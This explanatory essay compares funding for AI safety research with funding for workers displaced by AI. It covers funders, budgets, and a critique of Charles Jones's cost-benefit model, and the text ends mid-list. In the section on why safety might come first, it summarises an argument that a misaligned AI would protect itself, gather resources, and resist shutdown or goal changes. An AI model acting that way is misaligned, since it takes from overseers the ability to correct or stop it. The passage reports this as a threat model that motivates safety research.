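# Funding AI safety research or helping workers displaced by AI: how the two are compared

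## The two kinds of spending and who pays for them

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including harm from pursuing goals nobody intended. Help for displaced workers covers training, help with finding work, and income support for people who lose their jobs, or much of their pay, because AI now does work they used to do. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund both, sometimes from the same budget, and they disagree about which should get additional money.

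People who put safety research first mostly worry about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. People who put workers first are concerned with a smaller harm to people alive now. The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Economists often start from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but exposure does not measure jobs lost, since a highly exposed bookkeeper may lose her job or take on twice as many clients.

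### What each budget buys

Technical safety research centres on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend. Grants for it mostly pay for researchers and computing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The money pays for salaries well above the norm in universities and nonprofits, AI models that do part of the theoretical reasoning, and chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. A little goes to other research groups. The research produces either methods that justify more confidence in a system's alignment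 or evidence of why alignment is hard, and these results improve safety only once a developer or regulator acts on them.

That grant is unusually large. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 for alignment research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute, typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

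The other kind of spending helps workers displaced by AI. A payroll clerk in Ohio whose employer has automated her department, for example, could go to a public job centre. A counsellor there would first offer job placement, which includes help with the job search, advice and matching with employers, but no new occupational training. If that fails, the centre can pay for retraining, which teaches new occupational skills to people who have lost their jobs or may lose them. She might take a state-approved course for surgical technicians, then return to the counsellor for help finding a hospital that is hiring. The budget covers her tuition and the counsellor's time, and sometimes bus fares or childcare.

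Two kinds of help for displaced workers come up often in this debate. Sectoral training prepares people for jobs in specific industries with strong demand. Its providers usually screen applicants, work closely with employers and give trainees personal support. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, normally for a limited time. If a clerk who earned $60,000 takes a job that pays $45,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay her $7,500 a year.

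The word "training" also covers programmes that spend much less per person. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a £1 million gift to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people learn AI skills for work. That is £40 each if all 25,000 take part. The money may be well spent, but £40 could not turn a payroll clerk into a surgical technician, so headcounts from programmes like this should not be added to those from retraining.

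### Tools for comparing causes

A donor who wants to compare an alignment grant with a place on a training course needs a common measure, but none fits both well. All of the candidate measures are based on two ideas.

The marginal dollar is the next dollar spent, and its effect can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars before it. Funders who rank their options pay for the best ones first, so extra money usually goes to options further down the list. In an example from outside AI, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, while Coefficient lowered its own from 2,000 times a different benchmark to 1,000. By Coefficient's estimate, a grant that only just qualifies now does half as much good per dollar as one that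 only just qualified before.

The counterfactual, for a course or a grant, is what would have happened without the spending. If the clerk would have found equally good work within a month, her course achieved little, however happy she is with it. Resolution has no other funder at the start, which suggests that Coefficient's money made a real difference to its scale. But a donor who pays for something Coefficient would otherwise have covered has in effect given the money to Coefficient.

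Many philanthropists then apply a test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good would come of solving the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already receives. The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

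The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. The last factor is why the size of a field matters. A million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10% and a $1 billion field by 0.1%. If equal percentage increases bring equal progress, and the two problems are equally important, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

Much depends on that "if." Some work achieves nothing until a field is big enough to afford it, and in those cases the first dollars do less than later ones. A field may also be small because informed people looked at it and concluded there was nothing useful to do. The test also multiplies three rough guesses, so an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion.

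The value of a statistical life is the amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. Economists infer it largely from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. Suppose 100,000 workers each want $100 more to accept an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they want $10 million to accept a risk that will, on average, kill one of them. Analysts can use this figure to value a reduction in the risk of catastrophe in dollars, but it covers only people now living, not people who would never be born.

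For social programmes, economists often prefer the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients divided by the programme's net cost to government after changes in tax revenue and benefit payments. In an invented example, a course costs $10,000 and raises a trainee's after-tax income by $8,000 over the following years. If she also pays $2,000 more in tax and draws $1,000 less in benefits, the net cost is $7,000 and the ratio is 8,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 1.14. A foundation that pays for the same course gets less benefit per dollar, because it bears the full $10,000 while the government receives the $3,000. For alignment research the ratio is close to useless, because nobody can observe how much people gained from avoiding a catastrophe.

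### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, although other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025 across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

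These are commitments, and many of them run for years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. The billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore not all be spent that year. The totals also include security work and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. The two kinds of spending overlap in places, since part of Epoch's grant will pay for work on the economics of AI.

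Figures for the other funders are rougher. Those below rest on public statements and some guesswork.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Estimate for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Guess from early grants and its overall plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan |
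| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of a stated range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Rough estimate for a new fund |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Rough estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million | Its stated plan |

Including Coefficient's $1 billion, the 2026 column totals almost $1.8 billion, but the rows overlap. For example, Lightcone Commons draws on money from Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient funds BlueDot.

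The $250 million entry for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, looks especially doubtful. Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in mid-2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The safety of AI models is only one of that programme's four areas, alongside defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, and the effects of AI on young people. Unless later grants lean heavily towards model safety, $250 million is too high. A range of $1 billion to $1.8 billion for all philanthropic commitments in 2026 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

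Little is known about how much AI companies spend on their own safety work. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the foundation's resilience work, calls the industry's investment in model safety substantial but gives no figure. One calculation from about 2023 multiplied the likely size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture by salaries and overheads to get a total of $32 million a year. The companies have grown so much since then that the figure shows only how small the work once was. Company spending on safety could now exceed all of the philanthropic funding or be well below it.

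Governments pay for some research directly, though the sums are small next to the private grants of 2026. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023. By February 2026, the institute's Alignment Project had more than £27 million to give and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and additional money from Microsoft and other partners. In the United States, the National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

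### Who pays for displaced workers

In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation also committed an initial $250 million to a programme on jobs and the economy, separate from the $250 million in the table above. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, describes the programme's three parts. The first pays for better measurement of AI's effects on jobs, wages and prices. The second supports workers and communities through the disruption, with help during job search, easier access to unemployment insurance, wage insurance and routes into growing sectors. (Siddarth and Zaremba call the evidence on traditional retraining "mixed".) The third covers longer-term ways to share income if wages come to matter much less, such as public wealth funds and taxes on exceptional profits. The foundation has not published how the money is split among the three, so displaced workers could receive well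 under $250 million.

Press coverage has sometimes made the sum look larger. The headline of Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion...*, presents the foundation's entire pledge for the year as money for jobs, but the article says the pledge also covers life sciences, health and children's mental health.

The largest private effort for workers is RAISE US, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. It began with just over $500 million and a goal of $1 billion in multi-year commitments. By the end of October it had passed $735 million, with new money from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate funding*). Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation were already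 anchor partners. RAISE US does not disclose individual gifts, so it is impossible to tell whether the OpenAI Foundation's share comes out of its $250 million. Adding the two totals may therefore count some dollars twice.

RAISE US spends mostly on trials and hopes that states, and then Congress, will copy the ones that work. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists first partnerships with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas, the group supports an online service that uses AI to guide job seekers towards courses and employers. In Maryland, it plans a competitive fund for new ways of helping people change careers and a scheme to help displaced workers start businesses. Elsewhere, it is building apprenticeships in health care and manufacturing, and working with academics on trials of wage insurance and of short-time compensation,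 which tops up workers' pay when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs.

The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job...* questions how independent a group like RAISE US can be when AI companies supply so much of its money. RAISE US partly addresses this by not using corporate contributions to fund its Policy Lab, which tests ideas and makes recommendations to governments. Its state pilots and training grants have no such restriction.

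All of this is small beside public money. The main federal law on training and job search in the United States is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, or WIOA, which pays for the services the Ohio clerk used. For the programme year 2026 the core grants under its Title I come to $3.22 billion, according to the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I Allotments* (2026):

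- $1,396 million for dislocated workers, of which $1,095 million goes to the states by formula and most of the rest to a national reserve
- $948 million for young people
- $876 million for other adults

A further $675 million goes to the Employment Service, the public network for job search and placement. None of this funding is specific to AI. A welder whose plant moved abroad has the same claim on it as a clerk replaced by software. The formula for dislocated-worker funding uses each state's recent unemployment, including long-term unemployment, so a state with many office jobs exposed to AI gets nothing extra until people there are out of work.

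The budget has not grown along with concern about AI. WIOA's formula grants fell by about $10 million from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026. NAWB, the national association of the local boards that oversee the money, was somewhat relieved, since deep cuts had been proposed. Cuts were proposed again for fiscal 2027. The administration asked to reduce the Labor Department's discretionary budget by $2.6 billion, to $10.7 billion, and to merge many workforce programmes into block grants, according to CC Daily's *Déjà vu at DOL budget hearing* (2026). The House committee's bill would keep the money for dislocated workers steady but end the youth and adult grants, CC Daily's *House releases FY27 funding bill* (2026) reported. Those two grants make up more than half of the $3.22 billion. The Senate committee has written its own bill, and the Senate's figures prevailed for fiscal 2026.

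### What the totals imply

AI safety was a tiny field until recently. Total spending on it was around $9 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy, already the largest funder, gave about $46 million in 2023. Philanthropic funding has grown about sixfold since 2024, measured by Coefficient's commitments. A million dollars added 0.6% to Coefficient's safety portfolio in 2024 and adds 0.1% or less in 2026. Judged by neglectedness, the next dollar should therefore do roughly a sixth as much good as it did two years ago, if nothing else has changed. Funders who are scaling up think much else has changed, especially how soon dangerous systems may arrive. But the argument for funding safety research because almost nobody else does now relies on outdated figures.

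Which cause is now more neglected depends on which spending is counted. Private donors give more to AI safety than to displaced workers, and probably much more per year, because the RAISE US total covers several years. Including federal spending reverses the order, since WIOA's core grants alone provide $3.22 billion a year, not counting unemployment insurance. But that money has to serve everyone who needs work or training for any reason, and very little of it goes to testing what would help people whose whole occupation is shrinking. Advocates of safety research can also compare its funding with spending on AI itself. The Decoder puts the combined 2026 AI spending plans of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $725 billion, about 400 times even the high estimate for safety philanthropy.

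Money may not be the tightest limit. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its own grantmaking, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. The pool of money both causes draw on is also not fixed. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and had approved about $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its whole economic programme equals 0.15% of those assets.

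## The case for funding safety research first

Longtermism provides one well-known argument for safety research, but advocates can also argue from the interests of people alive today. A catastrophe could kill them, and governments already spend heavily to protect them from much smaller dangers. This argument can persuade someone who gives no weight to people not yet born.

### What a 1% risk is worth

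The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the shortest version of the argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP per head a year.

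Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones concedes that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk. A real budget removes only part of it, so its value depends on how large that part is. Jones built a model to account for this.

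### How Jones's model works

The full derivation is in the working paper of March 2025. Jones imagines a typical person living through a dangerous period of T years. She divides her income y between ordinary consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which covers anything that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of the period a single catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. Its probability, δ(x), falls as she spends more. She chooses x to maximise

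u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is her satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending a dollar on mitigation reduces her consumption now and raises her chance of surviving to enjoy V.

For the risk itself, Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. Each of N people contributes x, and α determines how quickly their contributions reduce the risk. The removable risk falls exponentially with spending, so each further dollar removes the same fraction of what remains. Returns are therefore highest at the start and decline smoothly.

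Nobody knows α, so Jones starts from a quantity that people can at least debate, the share ξ of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on mitigation. His baseline for ξ is half. One year's GDP is 1/T of the income of the whole period, so αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). With T at ten years, αN is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93.

The person should go on adding to x until the last dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much to her as the safety it could buy. Economists call this the first-order condition:

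u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of mitigation, multiplied by the value of surviving. Differentiating the risk function gives −δ′(x) = αNφδ₀e^(−αNx), and rearranging leaves

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(c)

Jones then fills in the numbers. Several are little more than guesses, so he also runs 10 million simulations that draw five of them at random from a range.

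| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀: extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ: share of that risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ: share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T: length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
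| θ: how fast extra consumption loses its appeal | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The 180 is $10 million divided by annual consumption per head of $56,000. An average American of 40 has about 40 years left but only 30 by the end of the period, which brings 180 down to 135. Discounting brings it to about 122. Income is set at 1, and with θ at 2 each dollar of consumption matters more as mitigation eats into the rest, which multiplies the right side by (1 − x)². The condition becomes

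e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)²

The two sides are equal at x = 0.158, which gives Jones's headline result that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65% of them.

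In a third of the simulations, optimal spending on safety research is zero because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the equation, this means the right side is below 1 when x is 0. At baseline it is 4.2 at that point, so it would fall below 1 if the removable risk were a fifth as large or the spending a fifth as effective.

### A mistake in the units

These results seem to rest on a mistake. In the equation, x is a share of ten years' income, because Jones sets one year's GDP at x = 1/10 when he calculates α. But the 122 is measured in single years of consumption. The model therefore compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.

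The January 2025 draft already contained both halves of the contradiction. There Jones values the removal of all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, and then recommends spending 15.8% a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP. Nobody should pay 1.58 for something worth 0.6. The actual bargain is worse, because the spending removes only two-thirds of the removable risk:

- Cost: 0.158 × 10 = 1.58 years of GDP
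- Fall in risk: from 1% to 0.67%, or 0.33 percentage points
- Benefit: 0.0033 × 122 = 0.41 years of GDP

In dollars, each person gives up about $88,000 of consumption for safety worth about $23,000.

To correct the equation, measure the value of life in ten-year units as well, so that 122 becomes 12.2:

e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 12.2 × (1 − x)² = 0.42 × (1 − x)²

At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.42. As x grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they never meet. On Jones's own baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero, and the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. With a year's GDP at its actual $85,000 a head, the first dollar buys about 28 cents' worth.)

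Later versions show no sign of a correction. Jones presents the same results in slides from August 2025, which also make the problem easy to see. They show that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, but a quarter of a percentage point, multiplied by 122, is worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. The published chapter probably has the same error. Its abstract still states that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats both the average of just over 8% and the third of simulations at zero.

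Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the paper's discussants, worked out a rough answer directly in dollars, about $1,000 a person. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, compared this with the baseline result of 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000, but didn't identify the units as the source of the gap.

### What survives the correction

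The short argument still holds, since $100,000 is 1% of $10 million. The model's reasoning also holds, but using it to justify any spending now requires stronger assumptions.

With everything else at baseline, some spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected model once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4%. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and returns to the original 15.8% at 10%, because a tenfold increase in risk exactly offsets the tenfold error. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The researchers were not asked about the next ten years alone, so their answers can't be used directly in the model. Still, Jones's conclusion holds for anyone who thinks the risk over the coming decade is that high, though it fails at 1%. With the simulations' own ranges and corrected units,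 a rough calculation gives zero optimal spending in more than four cases out of five. If the range for the risk runs up to 10%, some spending is worthwhile in about half.

Safety spending would also be justified if it were more effective than the baseline assumes. The baseline assumes that spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, a figure Jones chose without evidence. This implies that the first $100 billion lowers the risk by about 0.001 percentage points. For American lives alone to justify spending $100 billion, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.004 points, from 1% to 0.996%. That seems a modest requirement for a field whose philanthropic funders committed between $1 billion and $1.8 billion this year. If the best projects are much better than the typical project in a programme costing trillions, the first $100 billion could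 easily be four times as effective as the baseline assumes.

Jones's rough estimate, separate from the full model, points the same way. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, and arrives at spending of 1.8% of GDP a year. With consistent units, the figure is 0.18%, or about $55 billion a year, which is still dozens of times what philanthropists now give. Under this assumption the recommended spending is never zero, because the first dollars are extremely productive. Whether the estimate is $55 billion a year or zero therefore depends on which of two simple curves is used, and neither is fitted to data.

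The calculation also weighs American spending against American lives only, although research that prevented extinction would protect all eight billion people alive today. Valuing each of their lives at $10 million multiplies the benefit by about 24, so the first dollar would buy more than $6 worth of safety even on the corrected baseline. For a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, this is probably the best argument based only on people alive today. But health programmes in poor countries save lives for far less than $10 million each, so safety research may not be the best use of her money even at that return.

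### Other estimates from the present generation

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a chance of extinction an ideal planner would accept in exchange for the growth that very advanced AI could bring. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge. If AI takes over, growth could reach 30% a year provided the AI serves human interests, but with some probability it has other aims and everyone dies at once.

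The risk of extinction that the planner accepts depends heavily on θ. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk if θ is 1, a 0.28% risk if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When θ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling however rich people become, so if people are already near it, faster growth adds little to justify risking extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, in line with most estimates of how people treat risk, and conclude that the world spends far too little on safety.

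The planner's very low tolerance for risk depends on how far the paper sets today's consumption above the minimum needed to live. All three results fit a ratio of about 47,000, which would come from measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting the minimum at one dollar. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones values a life at $10 million, which spread over 40 years makes a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption. If the minimum is chosen to match Jones's figure, the risk the planner would accept rises from 0.28% to about 20%. The paper also finds that a planner would pay large sums to lower the risk, but this result uses the same utility function and so probably needs the same correction. The paper is more useful for its account of how a catastrophe might unfold than for its numbers.

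Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They use published estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, which is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, and some Americans will die of other causes first, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years. That is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

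AI accounts for a little over half of the total, so its share of the risk of death is about 0.6% per decade, well below the 2.4% at which the corrected version of Jones's model starts to recommend spending. However, Shulman and Thornley's argument does not depend on a model of the whole economy. They argue that many specific measures, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, would pass the cost-benefit tests governments already use. A measure can pass even if spending 16% of GDP would be absurd. Their examples are easier to picture for pandemics than for AI, where it is less clear which purchases would lower the risk.

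Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving future generations out of their case. If governments treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming harm, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on today's voters for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would still reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy based on strong longtermism, because governments currently do so little to reduce that risk.

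### Whether the public values its survival this way

All these calculations assume that extinction is as bad as the individual deaths added together. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's view that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that the public would pay what the model implies. She points to American efforts since 2015 to find and deflect asteroids, which may have halved the risk of a devastating strike. She estimates that they lowered the chance of the American population being wiped out over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, for about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses after allowing for ten years of ageing.

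The $0.75 million figure more likely reflects how governments set budgets than what people think their lives are worth in this setting. If it did reflect what people think their lives are worth, the case for safety spending would shrink by the same factor of ten. But as Chevalier notes, voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free. Americans also tell pollsters that they favour asteroid defence. Low past spending is therefore weak evidence that safety has little value, though it is good evidence that governments will not quickly spend several per cent of GDP on it.

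The free-rider problem strengthens the case for philanthropy. A country that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit, and an AI company gets even less. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down but none gains by slowing down alone. People who could reduce a danger will do too little about it if they get little of the benefit, and a donor who cares about everyone can fill some of the gap.

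### Why safety first, and why now

Worth funding is not the same as worth funding first. To put safety ahead of help for workers, advocates add two arguments about time.

The first argument is that losing control of AI could be irreversible. A government that neglects displaced clerks this year can still send them money next year. The delay hurts them, sometimes permanently, but officials can see the damage and change course. Growiec and Prettner argue that there would be no such chance if a badly aligned AI took control. A system pursuing almost any open-ended goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Once it controlled critical decisions, it would stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, so researchers would have to get alignment right the first time a system could take such control.

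Even a system that starts with good aims could cause trouble later, because people might learn that its original instructions were flawed or the system might change as it improves itself. Growiec and Prettner therefore want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it stays open to correction. They think AI is not corrigible by default, since an AI pursuing its present goals has reason to resist having them changed.

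Treating irreversibility as a reason to rate extinction worse than the earlier calculations did would count it twice, because the $10 million already includes the permanent loss of life. Irreversibility does affect the order of spending. Money for workers keeps much of its value if it arrives after the harm begins, whereas alignment research that arrives after a takeover is worthless. How far this favours safety research depends on whether a takeover would come without smaller failures first. If weaker systems fail in visible and recoverable ways, researchers will get some practice before they face a system capable of a takeover.

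The other argument is urgency. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was expanding its AI work quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. It also expects new donors and wants groups to be ready to use their donations well. It now approves some grants within days. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

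The corrected version of Jones's model gives some support for hurrying. The first dollar buys 52 cents' worth of safety if the danger comes in five years, 42 cents' worth if it comes in ten, and 26 cents' worth if it comes in twenty, because people have more of their lives left to lose when the danger comes sooner. The effect is modest, but the model leaves out the time it takes to build a research team, which is Coefficient's main point.

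The expected new money makes it harder to judge when to give. If large sums are coming and dangerous systems are more than a few years away, a donor today is mostly paying to prepare the field, which will be less neglected when later donors give. If dangerous systems arrive before the money does, donations made now matter far more than later ones. Coefficient is uncertain about when such systems will arrive, and thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if they are a long way off.

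### From a large total to the next dollar

Knowing the best total budget for safety research would not tell a donor how much good an extra donation would do. Suppose the right amount is $55 billion a year and the world spends $2 billion. A well-planned expansion would then be worthwhile, but the next million dollars might still do little good, because existing groups may be unable to hire good people fast enough.

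The totals also cover more than research. Jones counts anything that lowers the risk as mitigation, and in his August slides he suggests slowing AI development or concentrating on narrow systems for fields such as medicine. Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If most of the reduction in risk came from slowing development, a case for spending 1% of GDP on mitigation might justify only a small research budget, and the rest of the cost would be lost growth.

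Some safety funding could do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) objected that any such estimate has to assume how much risk each dollar removes. The commenter also pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's risk function, more spending always lowers the risk, so the function excludes that possibility.

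A donor needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce the risk, given that the field now receives a few billion dollars at most. Jones's calculations assume a value for this effect. At a meeting of growth economists in July 2025, Jones closed by asking what evidence there is that mitigation spending works.

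## The case for helping workers first

People who want to help workers first can find evidence more easily than Jones can, because training courses have graduates whose wages can be measured. Few of them deny that AI could be dangerous. Glenn Hubbard, who chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group come closest to a direct comparison in a commentary published in Mint as *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. They say that stopping AI from destroying humanity is important but "the bare minimum", and they want policymakers to give displaced workers just as much attention. Even they don't ask for workers to come first, so anyone who wants the full case for that has to assemble it from arguments that people make for other purposes.

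### Losses that have already begun

In May 2026 Meta laid off 8,000 employees and cited a shift to AI as the reason, according to the think tank Brookings. A donor could find these people and pay their rent next month. In *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers' Backs* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025), Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation and Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network told fellow funders that displacement was under way, pointing to unemployment among recent graduates, which was above the national average. Even the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, thinks it likely that 10% of jobs will be displaced within a decade, reports Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Safety research may end up protecting nobody, because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never come.

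But being visible doesn't make a harm larger. Suppose a donor can either prevent one layoff that is certain to happen or remove a 1-in-100 risk of layoff for each of 1,000 people. The second option saves ten jobs on average, even though no one will ever know which people would have lost them.

The cause of the visible job losses is also disputed. Employers may prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, thinks that blaming AI for unemployment distracts from the real problem, employers' excessive power over workers. If so, a fund for workers displaced by AI may be based on a mistaken view of why many people lost their jobs.

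This argument also supports only some of the spending on workers. It is a good reason to help the people Meta has already laid off, but most of the people who would gain from RAISE US's trials still have their jobs. Nobody knows which of them will lose those jobs, so they are statistical victims, much like the people a safety researcher hopes to protect.

### Acting under uncertainty

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, grants that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will displace people. But in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, it argued that this uncertainty is no excuse for not adopting policies that could help workers today.

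The paper seems to be the 70-page plan by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, and Jacob Leibenluft, who served under Obama and Biden. A hostile summary, Free Beacon's *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’*, lists four proposals with prices:

- $20 billion over five years for firms that find ways to avoid layoffs, for example by reassigning staff or shortening the working week without cutting pay
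- $15 billion for states to spend on career planning, personal support and more intensive training
- $10 billion over five years for innovation grants from the Department of Labor
- $1 billion over five years for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track changes in the labour market as they happen

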